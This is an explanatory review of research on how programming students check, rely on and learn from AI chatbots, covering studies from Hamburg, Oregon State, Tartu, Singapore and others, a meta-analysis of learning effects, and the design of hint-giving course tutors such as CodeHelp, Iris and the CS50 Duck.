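In AlOmar's assignment, students had to check ChatGPT's suggestions with the static analysis tool PMD. Most coursework doesn't require such a step, so students decide for themselves whether to read an answer closely, compare it with the exercise or hand it in without checking it. As chatbots improve, students have less reason to check their answers, and beginners often don't know enough to check them well.

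### How better chatbots can reduce checking

A wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the student misses the error. The share of answers for which this happens is:

undetected error rate = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the student notices. The table uses invented figures to show how the two rates interact.

| | Accuracy | Detection rate | Wrong answers per 100 | Noticed | Missed |
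|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbot, careful student | 80% | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Better chatbot, careful student | 98% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Better chatbot, student who rarely checks | 98% | 5% | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| The same student on unusual exercises | 80% | 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 |

Undetected errors fall from 10% in the first row to 1.9% in the third even though the student almost stops checking answers, so a teacher who sees only the homework would see an improvement.

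The student's change of habit is understandable. If each check takes two minutes, the careful student spends 20 minutes finding each error with the older chatbot and 200 minutes with the better one. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking its output takes more effort.

The last row shows the risk. A chatbot's accuracy is an average, and it can be much lower on some exercises, such as the one that swapped the inputs of a Church numeral. A student who has stopped checking because the chatbot is nearly always right may not notice when an exercise is one of these exceptions.

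The formula treats all errors as equally easy to notice, but the errors that better chatbots still make may well be harder to notice. It also ignores correct answers that students reject. Nor does it measure learning, since a student who copies a hundred correct programs has an undetected error rate of zero, however little they have learned.

### Asking, submitting, failing and asking again

In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) recorded what students did with a chatbot that usually gave them wrong answers. In late 2023, 37 students from a first-semester course at the University of Hamburg volunteered to solve a Java exercise. They could use a chatbot running GPT-3.5 if they wanted. The researchers wrote a new exercise because ChatGPT could already solve most of the existing ones.

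In the exercise, students saw the code of a class called Dog, in which one method mishandled `null`, Java's value for "no object". They had to find this method and call it in a way that caused an error inside Dog. Passing `null` wherever possible did not work, so they had to trace the code. In a second, easier part, they added the missing check. An automatic tester gave immediate feedback, and students could submit as often as they liked.

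Fourteen students never used the chatbot. Of the 23 who did, 17 asked it for a full solution at some point. Only seven of the 80 solutions it produced for the first part were correct. In the logs, many students repeatedly submitted code that failed, asked the chatbot for a new version, pasted it in and failed again. When students changed their code after using the chatbot, 54% of the new submissions were the chatbot's code with no meaningful changes. Only 2.5% applied something the chatbot had explained in words.

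None of the students submitted generated code on their first attempt, and most made at least two attempts before asking for code. They seem to have given up on their own reasoning only after getting stuck. Nearly all the generated solutions came with an explanation, but students rarely asked about these explanations. They wrote only two prompts asking for an explanation of a generated answer after it had turned out to be wrong.

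The tester checked every submission, but students could not tell from a failed test what was wrong with the reasoning behind the code. They had to read the code to find out, and they could put this off by asking for another version. The chatbot apologised for its mistakes in ten sessions, 14 times in one of them. Rahe and Maalej cite older research in which explanations of a system's errors increased people's trust in it, so the apologies may have encouraged some students to keep asking.

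In one session, the chatbot wrongly claimed that the code in the exercise had no fault, so the task had no solution. The student concluded that the study was a trick connected to psychology, and left. Another student received a solution that was correct except for the word `static` in its first line, which the tester did not accept. The chatbot removed the word, but the student copied only the lines below the first line and kept the old first line. The student then repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there, and submitted a working solution nine minutes after the first correct answer. The tester's message had described the problem in terms that the course had not yet introduced.

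Students who used the chatbot completed the exercise somewhat less often than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also spent longer on it, 26 minutes on average compared with 15, though the difference in time was not significant among students who solved both parts. Weaker students may have been more likely to ask for help.

A chatbot from 2026 would very likely solve this exercise on the first request. The student would then need to paste only once, and the log would show a correct submission but not whether the student had read it.

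Some students got into a similar loop even with GPT-4o and ordinary exercises. In the Japanese course, Ma and colleagues found that students made at least three debugging requests in a row in 80 of 635 sessions. Students submitted code an average of 11.9 times in these sessions, compared with 4.8 times in sessions with a single prompt. More confused students will probably need more prompts and more attempts anyway, so the loop did not necessarily cause the extra submissions.

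### More frustration and no more finished work

In *How Far Are We?*, Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly split 22 students from software engineering courses at Oregon State University into two equal groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and the other could use any online resource except generative AI. In May and June 2023, the students had 40 minutes to repair three functions in a small Python program, remove signs of poor design such as unused imports, and submit their changes through GitHub.

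The median overall score was 4 in both groups. The ChatGPT group did somewhat worse at repairing functions and somewhat better at removing poor design, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 11 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm. The groups differed most clearly in frustration, with a median rating of 14 in the ChatGPT group and 9 in the other (p = 0.008).

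Much of the trouble came from a function that used a little-known weather library. The code passed geographical coordinates to a method that expected a postal code and a country, and students had to find the right method. ChatGPT invented parameters and suggested impossible uses of the library. Before the first task, six of the 11 students expected ChatGPT to provide all the information they needed, but afterwards all 11 said it had provided only some. Several relied instead on their own experience or used only the parts of an answer that looked right. One student wondered whether they had asked the question wrongly.

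So these students often noticed that an answer was wrong, but dealing with the errors took effort, and they finished no more work than the other group. Part of their frustration may have come from the study itself, because only the ChatGPT group had to answer questions about the chatbot before and after every task. Students in trial sessions had found an earlier version of these questions burdensome. The ChatGPT group also could not look up the library's documentation, which a student at home would probably have done.

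### Why beginners miss errors

In *Can Students without Prior Knowledge Use ChatGPT to Answer Test Questions?* (Shoufan, 2023), computer engineering students used ChatGPT to answer old test questions on topics they had not yet learned. Shoufan compared their scores with those of earlier students who had answered the same questions in a quiz or exam. Depending on the type and content of the question, the ChatGPT group's average ranged from 2.55 standard deviations below the earlier students' average to 1.23 above it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average ChatGPT user would rank below about 99% of the earlier students at the lower end and above about 89% at the upper end. The ChatGPT group did best on questions about concepts and about what a piece of code does, and did badly on completing code and on questions with images.

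Much of this range probably reflects what ChatGPT could do in 2023. Current chatbots can read images and would do much better on most of these questions. But these students had little to compare the bad answers with, while a student who had learned the topic could have corrected some of them. A student who asks whether a Java interface can contain constants and gets the false answer from the Tartu exam has the same problem.

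Students who are aware of how they think may still need to know the subject to judge an AI answer. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people's ratings of their own awareness of how they think did not reliably predict how far they trusted AI answers. Their ability to evaluate an answer depended heavily on whether they knew the subject. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes projects in which some students did not cross-check code that appeared to work before adding it, and the errors showed up only later, when the program ran.

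Beginners do find fault with chatbots' answers, but mostly for reasons other than errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) studied journals in which 145 first-year students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools during a course mainly about requirements and design. The students reported stepping in 172 times, for example by changing an answer or asking again. In 74% of these cases, the answer did not suit the task, for example because it was too general or too complicated. Only 17% of the cases, or about 3% of all exchanges, involved an error.

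There may have been few clear errors to find, since design questions often have several good answers. But beginners can also tell more easily that an answer is too complicated for their project than that it is false. Students felt more confident in their evaluation when they judged an answer perfect than when they found minor flaws. Their confidence is weak evidence that the answer was correct, because a student who missed an error could also judge the answer perfect.

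Correct answers can mislead students about their own abilities. A student who can follow every line of a working program with a clear explanation may conclude that they could have written it. Following a program is usually much easier than writing one, so this belief can be an "illusion of competence". Rahe and Maalej cite studies in which AI tools made programmers feel more productive, or made them think they understood more, without a corresponding improvement.

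People sometimes notice what they don't understand after using AI. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey on AI-assisted software development in which 93% of 116 respondents said AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. It is harder for students to notice this when they don't have to explain or change the code.

### Checking in longer projects

In *Analysis of Student-LLM Interaction in a Software Engineering Project* (2025), Agrawal, Shariffdeen and colleagues followed 126 students at the National University of Singapore for 13 weeks. In 21 teams of six, the students built a tool that analyses programs written in a small language made for the course. The university gave them the paid version of ChatGPT as well as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and encouraged them to use both. Even so, five teams reported no AI-generated code.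 Across all teams, 40,482 of 582,117 lines, or 7%, came from AI.

Students had to label this code themselves, so the true share may have been higher. A project with coding agents in 2026 could easily contain far more of it. The researchers also had direct evidence from chat logs and the finished code, which showed that the code in the projects became more similar to ChatGPT's original version from one milestone to the next.

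Agrawal and colleagues think this partly reflects growing dependence and partly better prompts, since students learned to give ChatGPT more detail about their project. The similarity alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because a student who pastes a function unchanged may have read every line and found nothing to correct, or may not have read it at all. The amount of generated code in the projects also grew more slowly later on, from 535 labelled pieces at the first milestone to 699 at the second and 730 at the third.

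*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) instead used surveys and focus groups to ask 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada what it was like to design and build a web application in teams over a semester. Some students described leaving design decisions to AI and then accepting code they could not evaluate. When something broke, they did not understand their own program well enough to repair it, so they had to ask the AI again. This resembles the loop in Hamburg, but it lasted much longer and involved a whole system. Students said they felt ashamed and frustrated, and one called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter".

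Unfamiliar technology, deadlines and the expectation that they would use AI pushed some students to use its answers without checking them. Others kept or regained control by having the AI work in small steps that they could test, or by editing its plan before it wrote any code. These are students' own accounts, and they don't show how common either experience was.

Checking may also be easier for some parts of a project than for others. In *Students' Perception of ChatGPT in Software Engineering*, Baresi, De Lucia and colleagues (2025) used surveys and interviews in five courses at four universities. Students found ChatGPT more useful for coding and debugging than for analysis and design, possibly because they can run code to see whether it works, while a wrong relationship in a class diagram produces no error message. But ChatGPT may also have been better at code, and students' opinions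 of its usefulness don't show how carefully they checked its answers.

### What students say about their own checking

Nizamani and colleagues surveyed 211 students at Virginia Tech after each of seven assignments in the fall of 2025. Depending on the assignment, 93% to 100% of those who had used an LLM said they had verified its output through their own reasoning, tests, web searches or a combination of these.

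The share of students who said they had run tests ranged from 88% on an algorithms assignment to 28% on a report about usability. The algorithms assignment required students to write tests, so some of that testing would have happened anyway. Between 71% and 82% said they had used their own reasoning, which could mean tracing every line or just glancing at the answer. The course had taught students about the limitations of LLMs, and they knew they were supposed to assess the answers.

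*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* measures a stricter form of checking. Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, although 73% ran the code and checked its output. The two surveys are compatible if most people do some checking but few check everything. All but one of the 116 respondents had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

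Neither survey measured what people did. Shakiba and Chaffey cite a study in which neither the trust nor the scepticism people expressed reliably predicted whether they checked AI output. At the University of Victoria, focus groups and written comments revealed that students had stopped using their own judgement, but the multiple-choice survey questions did not.

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 students in 12 AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the United States in spring 2026. They asked when students turned to AI and what they used it for. "Early reliance" meant consulting AI before thinking independently, searching for information or asking an instructor. "Cognitive reliance" meant using AI for tasks such as recalling facts, organising ideas, evaluating work or solving problems.

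Students who turned to AI first (early reliance) reported both more academic benefit and more negative effects, after the researchers controlled for the other survey measures. Those who relied more on AI for demanding work (cognitive reliance) reported more positive effects, such as saving time and making progress when stuck. Asking AI for help with demanding work may therefore be less of a problem than asking it first. But these are correlations between students' own ratings, and the score for negative effects includes worries that classmates were using AI to gain an unfair advantage.

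The connection between early reliance and negative effects was strongest among students with high scores for "evaluation literacy", and absent among those with low scores. This is surprising if such literacy protects students. Perhaps students who know what good checking involves are more aware of what they are skipping, while others think they are more competent than they are. However, most of the questions used to calculate this score asked how important students thought checking was, so a high score does not mean that a student checked.

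### When it is reasonable not to check

Professional programmers regularly delegate routine work by using libraries whose code they have never read and letting their editors complete lines. Cassee and colleagues distinguish between "cognitive offloading", which means deliberately giving a limited task to a tool, and "cognitive surrender", which means adopting its output with minimal scrutiny. A teacher who sees only the finished code can't easily tell which happened.

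A student can reasonably leave an answer unchecked if a serious error would soon become obvious and be easy to fix, and if the student does not need to practice the work the chatbot did. A student who leaves an answer unchecked when either condition is not met is relying on the chatbot too much.

For the first condition, a student can compare the cost of checking with the cost of missing an error. Checking saves time on average if:

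(1 − accuracy) × detection rate × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

In the earlier invented example, the better chatbot was wrong 2% of the time, and the careful student noticed half of its errors. If a check takes two minutes, it is worthwhile only when a missed error would take more than 200 minutes to fix. Fixing the wrong colour on a button would take far less time than that, but fixing a badly designed database from the start of a team project could take far more, because the rest of the program would depend on it.

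Beginners will often have trouble estimating how accurate the chatbot is on their exercise and how many of its errors they would notice. It therefore makes sense for them to run the code every time and compare the result with the exercise's requirements, because this takes little effort and less knowledge than a full review.

The second condition depends on the course and the student. Someone in a networking course can reasonably have a chatbot style a web page, but in a web development course, styling the page may be the exercise. A final-year student who has written many sorting functions loses little by asking for another one, while a first-year student may lose the practice the exercise was meant to give. A course might also decide that students no longer need to write certain kinds of code by hand. It would have to tell them so, because students usually can't tell from an exercise which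 parts they are meant to practise.

The Hamburg students who kept pasting in new versions met only the first condition. The tester caught their wrong answers without lowering their grade, but tracing the code was the purpose of the exercise. One of the Singapore teams, by contrast, asked ChatGPT for a stub, a simple stand-in for another part of their program. A mistake in it would probably have shown up the first time they used it, and students at that stage would have learned little from typing it themselves.

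## What students can do afterwards without the chatbot

Students who let a chatbot do their exercises may not discover what they missed until they have to work alone. On average, students who practised programming with AI have done about as well in exams without it as students who practised on their own. But this average comes from a few very different studies, so AI could easily have harmed students in some courses and helped them in others.

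### What a study needs to measure learning

Homework scores often can't show a difference in learning even if there is one. *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (Lepp, 2027) compared people who did and did not use AI in two online Python courses. Participants took the weekly tests at home without supervision, and only their best attempt counted. In the shorter course, AI users averaged 9.79 points out of 10 and non-users 9.86. In the longer one, the averages were 9.89 and 9.88. Because nearly everyone scored close to full marks, the scores are almost useless for telling who could program.

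Work done with AI can also make people look more capable than they are. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. Their second-phase results overestimated how well they did in the third. In the third phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

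To find out what students have learned with a chatbot, researchers have to take it away and test them under the same conditions as a comparison group that studied without one. The comparison is necessary because most students improve during a course anyway. Assigning students to groups at random makes it less likely that one group starts out much stronger, and a test at the start shows whether it did. A second exam some weeks later is also useful, since a student may remember a solution for a day but be unable to write a similar program a month later. In ordinary courses, it is hard to stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT at home, which makes the two groups more alike and any effect look smaller than it is.

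### Ten studies combined

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of learning with 1,069 participants in total. Each study compared the exam results of people who had learned programming with and without AI. The researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

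The standard deviation measures how much students' scores vary, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. For studies that also tested students at the start, the researchers compared the groups' improvement instead. The last column of the table converts g to points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Exams | Results | g | 95% interval | Difference in points |
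|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 | 2 (−3 to 7) |
| Without AI | 8 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 | −1 (−5 to 4) |
| AI allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 | 11 (4 to 19) |

One study contributed two results. The overall figure of 0.14 includes three studies in which the AI group could still use AI in the exam, so they compared students who had a chatbot with students who didn't. Maier and colleagues also rated all three results as having a high or critical risk of bias. The figure for what students can do alone is −0.06.

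That figure is close to zero, but the interval around it is wide. Average effects anywhere from a loss of about 5 points on the example exam to a gain of about 4 fit the data reasonably well. The studies therefore make a very large average harm or benefit unlikely, but they don't show that the average effect is zero.

The effect also seems to vary between studies. Maier and colleagues estimate that 86% of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than chance. Whether the exam allowed AI explains about 45% of the variance in the true effects. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the effect on unaided exams would be somewhere between −0.8 and 0.7 in most studies. On the example exam, that range runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 10.

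Only six of the ten studies were about university students; the others involved school pupils, some in middle school. Seven lasted less than ten weeks. Neither age nor duration made a detectable difference, but with so few studies the researchers could easily have missed one. The search ended on December 5, 2025, and most of the studies used OpenAI's models, so the results provide little evidence about a semester with a 2026 coding agent.

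### Large gains in practice, small ones later

One of the ten studies shows especially clearly how far practice scores can differ from exam scores. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught basic Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. They paired learners with similar scores on an initial test in Scratch, a programming language made of visual blocks. They then randomly assigned one learner from each pair to use Codex, an OpenAI model that turned descriptions into code. Over seven sessions, the learners worked through up to 45 programming tasks. After each task, every learner had to change a working program without Codex.

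| Average score | With Codex in practice | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, practice | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| Writing code, next day | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Writing code, a week later | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Changing code, practice | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Changing code, next day | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Changing code, a week later | 47.5% | 34.8% |

The Codex group's 36-point lead in writing code was gone by the next day. A week later, the group was ahead again, but chance could explain the difference. The study was also too small to rule out harm. The published figures are consistent with the Codex group being anywhere from about 17 points worse to 13 points better at writing code the next day.

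Codex users submitted its code unchanged in about half of the tasks they used it for. They may have avoided falling behind because they then had to modify the program themselves, which most homework doesn't require.

Learners who scored in the top half on the Scratch test seemed to benefit most from Codex. A week later, those who had practised with it scored 86% on writing code, compared with 63% for those who had practised without it. In the bottom half, the scores were 34% with Codex and 36% without. Each of the four groups had fewer than 20 learners, so the pattern is only suggestive.

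*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) describes two similar experiments with students at a German university, most of whom had never used Python. Participants took a test, spent 45 minutes on a course with 24 exercises, and took a second test. A random half could use GPT-3.5 during the course but not in the tests. Participants earned one euro for each question they solved in the second test. The table shows the average number of questions solved.

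| | First test (of 20) | Exercises (of 24) | Final test (of 20) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with AI | 3.6 | 16.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Experiment 1, without | 3.1 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Experiment 2, with AI | 3.7 | 18.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Experiment 2, without | 2.6 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

In both experiments, which had 107 and 69 participants, the AI group improved slightly more than the other group, but the difference was not significant. In the second, the AI group solved nearly four more exercises than the other group, but its test score improved by less than one question more.

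In the first experiment, the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, a difference from the second that the researchers had not planned. Once participants could copy and paste, the average number of messages to the chatbot rose from 4.5 to 7.7, and the share asking for a solution rose from 42% to 64%. Requests for explanations did not become more common. In the second experiment, participants sent 42% of their requests for solutions without having tried the exercise.

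Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but understand each one less. They base this on a comparison of participants who had solved the same number of exercises, in which each request for a solution was associated with 0.31 fewer correct answers in the final test and each request for an explanation with 0.25 more. But a student who solved 18 exercises with the chatbot's code has not done the same practice as one who solved 18 alone, so the comparison itself partly produces the result. Without the adjustment for exercises solved, requests for explanations had no association with the final score, and the association for solutions was weaker and not clearly different from zero.

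The same caution applies to the finding that AI harmed students who knew less at the start. They did worse only when the analysis adjusted for exercises solved. Without that adjustment, AI made almost no difference to their final score but raised the score of students who knew more at the start by about two and a half questions. AI therefore widened the gap mostly by helping the stronger students.

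Participants with AI also rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their actual improvement would predict. Students who feel they have learned a lot have little reason to change how they work.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a clear loss in what developers could do without AI after learning with it. They had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Most were junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year (InfoQ, 2026). According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, while the other half had only web search and documentation. After two programming tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI.

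Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The difference is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the other group's score, though news reports describe it as "17% lower". In standard deviations it is about 0.7, far outside the interval for the average of unaided exams. The developers took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

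These developers may have lost more than the German students because those with AI and those without it had the same two tasks. In the German experiments, AI users could partly make up for shallow practice by doing more exercises. A course with fixed assignments is more like the Trio study, since students who finish early usually don't get extra practice.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, developers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Those who delegated everything worked somewhat faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only the average effect is causal, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Curiosity about how a library works may lead someone both to ask more questions and to do better on the quiz.

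Other randomised trials have found both gains and losses in unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another group of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

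All the programming experiments used models that are now old, but this matters less here than in studies of accuracy, because students could already get right answers by copying. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 beginners' tasks directly from their descriptions, and GPT-3.5 could solve every question in the German experiments.

### Evidence from ordinary courses

Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They had ChatGPT answer each homework question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code resembled the most similar of those answers. Students whose code for a question closely resembled ChatGPT's did better on that question but slightly worse on later ones.

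This could simply reflect when students chose to use ChatGPT, so the researchers looked at periods when it was unavailable. An outage forces students working at the time to do without ChatGPT, regardless of their ability. In this analysis, a fully ChatGPT-like answer lowered the grade on each later question by 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the advantage on the current question disappeared.

The outages make this stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but the later questions were also homework, and students could use ChatGPT for those too. The size of the effect on heavy users is also hard to believe, because ten copied answers would lower every later grade by 0.6, and the average grade was 0.95. The researchers call the decline long-term, although the courses lasted only four or five weeks.

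*Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026) measured how students performed without AI in the first-year Java course at Tartu whose tests Lepp and Kaimre gave to chatbots. Students could use AI for homework but not in the two programming tests or the exam. In a week 11 survey, 210 of them reported how often they used AI to generate code, find errors and get explanations. Lepp sorted these students into five profiles.

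| Use of AI | Students | Second test (of 16) | Exam (of 33) | Own rating of understanding (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 13.11 | 26.59 | 3.67 |
| Low | 50 | 12.16 | 24.70 | 3.48 |
| Moderate | 64 | 12.53 | 25.82 | 3.28 |
| High, but little code generation | 32 | 12.48 | 25.25 | 3.38 |
| Very high for everything | 37 | 11.12 | 25.41 | 3.19 |

Exam and test scores did not differ significantly between the profiles, and students gained nothing measurable from using AI on their own initiative. Lepp had labelled the fourth profile "smart" because earlier research favoured this way of using AI, but these students did no better than the others.

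The study could still have missed a modest difference. On the second test, students with very high use scored two points (about 0.4 standard deviations) lower than those who used no AI, but the two groups were too small to rule out chance. Across all students, more frequent use was weakly correlated with lower scores, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.19.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large introductory course at a US university that taught programming with GitHub Copilot from the first week. Students learned to write prompts, break problems into parts and test the results. They could not use Copilot on most of the exam questions. The final exam included seven questions that researchers had given to students internationally before such tools existed. The 535 students who answered most of these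 questions did about as well as the earlier students, and 11% better on one that asked them to explain a piece of code in plain English.

This result is encouraging for courses that teach with AI, but the study had no comparison group at the same university, whose students may be stronger or weaker than the international average. The seven questions also tested only whether students could read code. A loss would be most likely to appear in writing programs from scratch, which the course deliberately emphasized less.

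In each of two surveys, about a quarter of the students who responded felt they relied on Copilot too much. One wrote, "I know people who can't code because of co-pilot." Students with previous programming experience scored about three points higher on the exams than similar students without it, but their project grades were about the same. Vadaparty and colleagues think projects may reduce inequalities between students. But students could use Copilot for the projects, which may have hidden differences in what they could do alone.

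### Do struggling students use AI more?

If heavy users do worse in exams, AI may have harmed their learning, or they may have used it heavily because they were already struggling. In a hypothetical course, half the students are struggling and would score 60 in the exam without AI, while the other half would score 80. If 70% of the struggling students and 30% of the others become heavy users, the heavy users will average 66 and the rest 74, even if AI has no effect on anyone's score. If AI raised every heavy user's score by five points, they would still average three points less than the rest.

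In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) studied an online web development course that offered AI feedback on wrong answers. In the first half of 2026, students solved 95.6% of the steps of a final project if they had received AI feedback earlier in the same part of the course, and 98.1% if they hadn't. On its own, this difference might suggest that the feedback did harm.

But the students who received feedback needed more attempts on project steps they began before their first feedback, with a median of 1.5 compared with 1.0 for students who never received any. The 53 students with project steps both before and after their first feedback showed no clear change. Earlier difficulties are therefore a plausible explanation for the lower success rate, but the analysis of attempts doesn't prove this, because it covers only steps that students solved and some of the earlier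 steps may have continued after the feedback began.

The Tartu data are harder to interpret. Very heavy users found the homework and the first test more difficult than non-users did and rated their understanding lower, which fits the idea that struggling students turn to AI. But their grades in the previous programming course were no worse. They may have started to struggle only with Java, or heavy use may itself have left them less sure of what they knew. Lepp suggests that AI may have helped struggling students keep up, which would explain why their exam results were similar. A single survey near the end of the course can't distinguish between these explanations.

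### Does it depend on how students use the chatbot?

On average, students with access to AI do about as well in unaided exams as those without it, and the German students with access improved slightly more than those without. The claim that chatbots generally harm learning is therefore too strong, but the Trio study shows that access can do substantial harm in at least some conditions.

A more popular claim is that asking the chatbot for explanations helps students, while asking for ready-made solutions harms them. Many of the results fit this claim, including the quiz scores of the developers who asked about concepts. But in nearly all of these studies, people chose how to use AI, so the weaker students may have asked for solutions and the more interested ones for explanations.

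Two results count against a simple version of the claim. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, being able to copy and paste led students to request about three more solutions each, but their final score fell by only a quarter of a question out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At Tartu, students who often asked for explanations scored slightly lower on the second test, and the correlation was almost the same as for generating code (both −0.18).

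How students use a chatbot probably still matters, because a student who asks for a solution before trying the exercise gets no practice in solving it. The data don't yet show how large the effect is, or that asking for explanations improves exam results. To separate the effect of how students use a chatbot from differences between the students themselves, researchers have to control what the chatbot provides, as trials of hint-giving assistants do.

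Such trials also need to be large. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or three points on the example exam, could matter to a student near the pass mark. A simple randomised experiment needs about 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The ten studies that Maier and colleagues combined averaged 107 participants each, across all groups.

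## Course assistants that give hints instead of solutions

Course assistants usually hold back full solutions so that students still have to do the exercises themselves. Students generally like these assistants and solve more exercises with them than alone. In the few experiments that also tested students afterwards, hints didn't measurably harm learning, but mostly didn't improve it either.

### From question to hint

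A course assistant differs from a general-purpose chatbot mainly in what its software adds to the student's question and how it handles the model's reply.

*CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly simple design. The student fills in a form with the programming language, the code, any error message and the question. One prompt has the model judge whether this is enough information, and if it isn't, the student sees a request for details above the answer. A second prompt asks for an explanation and forbids code. The software generates two replies and keeps the one that follows the rules better. If that reply still contains a block of code, a third prompt has another model rewrite the reply, because deleting the block could leave sentences that refer to missing code.

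Iris, a tutor at the Technical University of Munich, needs less information from the student because it is part of Artemis, the platform where students receive and submit their exercises. As Bassner, Frankford and Krusche (2024) explain in *Iris*, the model first rates the question's relevance from 1 to 10, and if the rating is below 5, Iris asks the student to rephrase the question. The model then chooses which of the student's files to read, and Artemis adds the exercise text and the results of automatic tests. After drafting a reply, the model checks it against its instructions, which forbid code, pseudocode and concrete steps, and rewrites it if it breaks them.

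Some assistants also use course material. Harvard's introductory computer science course, CS50, has a chatbot called the CS50 Duck. In *Teaching CS50 with AI*, Liu, Zenke and colleagues (2024) cut the lecture captions into 30-second pieces. For questions on the course forum, the software finds the pieces closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2026) describe a tutor from Karlsruhe in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*. It uses course texts with labelled sections, such as hints, common misconceptions, and solutions that the model must not show.

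CodeHelp lets the teacher list words it should avoid. For example, if beginners are supposed to add up numbers with a loop, the teacher can exclude Python's `sum` function, which does it in one step. CodeHelp had kept suggesting methods the class had not covered, as the chatbots did on the Tartu exercises. Liffiton and colleagues added this feature during the semester in response, and it largely solved the problem.

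### The same bug with and without a solution

The bug in the earlier shipping function shows the difference between a hint and a solution. Orders of 50 euros or more should ship free, but the student wrote `if total > 50`.

If a student pastes the exercise and the function into a general-purpose chatbot and asks what is wrong, the chatbot will probably answer that `>` should be `>=` and provide a corrected function to copy. An assistant like Iris already has the exercise and the failed test for an order of 50 euros, so it can find the bug even if the student only types "why does this fail".

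Iris has four levels of help and moves to the next one only if the student is still stuck. Iris' *Pedagogical Approach* gives examples for other exercises. For this bug, the hints might be:

| Level | Kind of help | Possible hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pointer | Compare your `if` line with the rule for free shipping. |
| 2 | Question | What does your function return for an order of exactly 50 euros? |
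| 3 | General advice | When a rule has a limit, decide whether the limit itself is included. |
| 4 | Similar problem | A lift can carry up to eight people. Would a check for "fewer than eight" allow a group of eight? |

The correction is a single character, so the second hint nearly reveals it. But the hint also shows the student a way to find such bugs, by trying the value at the limit. On a larger exercise, each hint would leave the student with much more to do.

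### Solutions that get through

Instructions alone have not reliably stopped models from giving solutions. *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 10 million messages between students and the CS50 Duck. Despite its instructions, the Duck included a block of code in 22% of its replies and at least once in 48% of conversations. The share of replies with code rose from 20% to 25% after the course switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that their instructions had become so long and detailed that the model followed each one less well.

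A block of code might only illustrate a command or repeat the student's own lines, while a reply without one can still give away the solution. In one of CodeHelp's published examples, a student's function was supposed to remove a character from a word, but it called a method that Python's strings do not have. CodeHelp named the right method, explained what to put in its brackets and included the finished call in the middle of a sentence, so the student only had to copy it.

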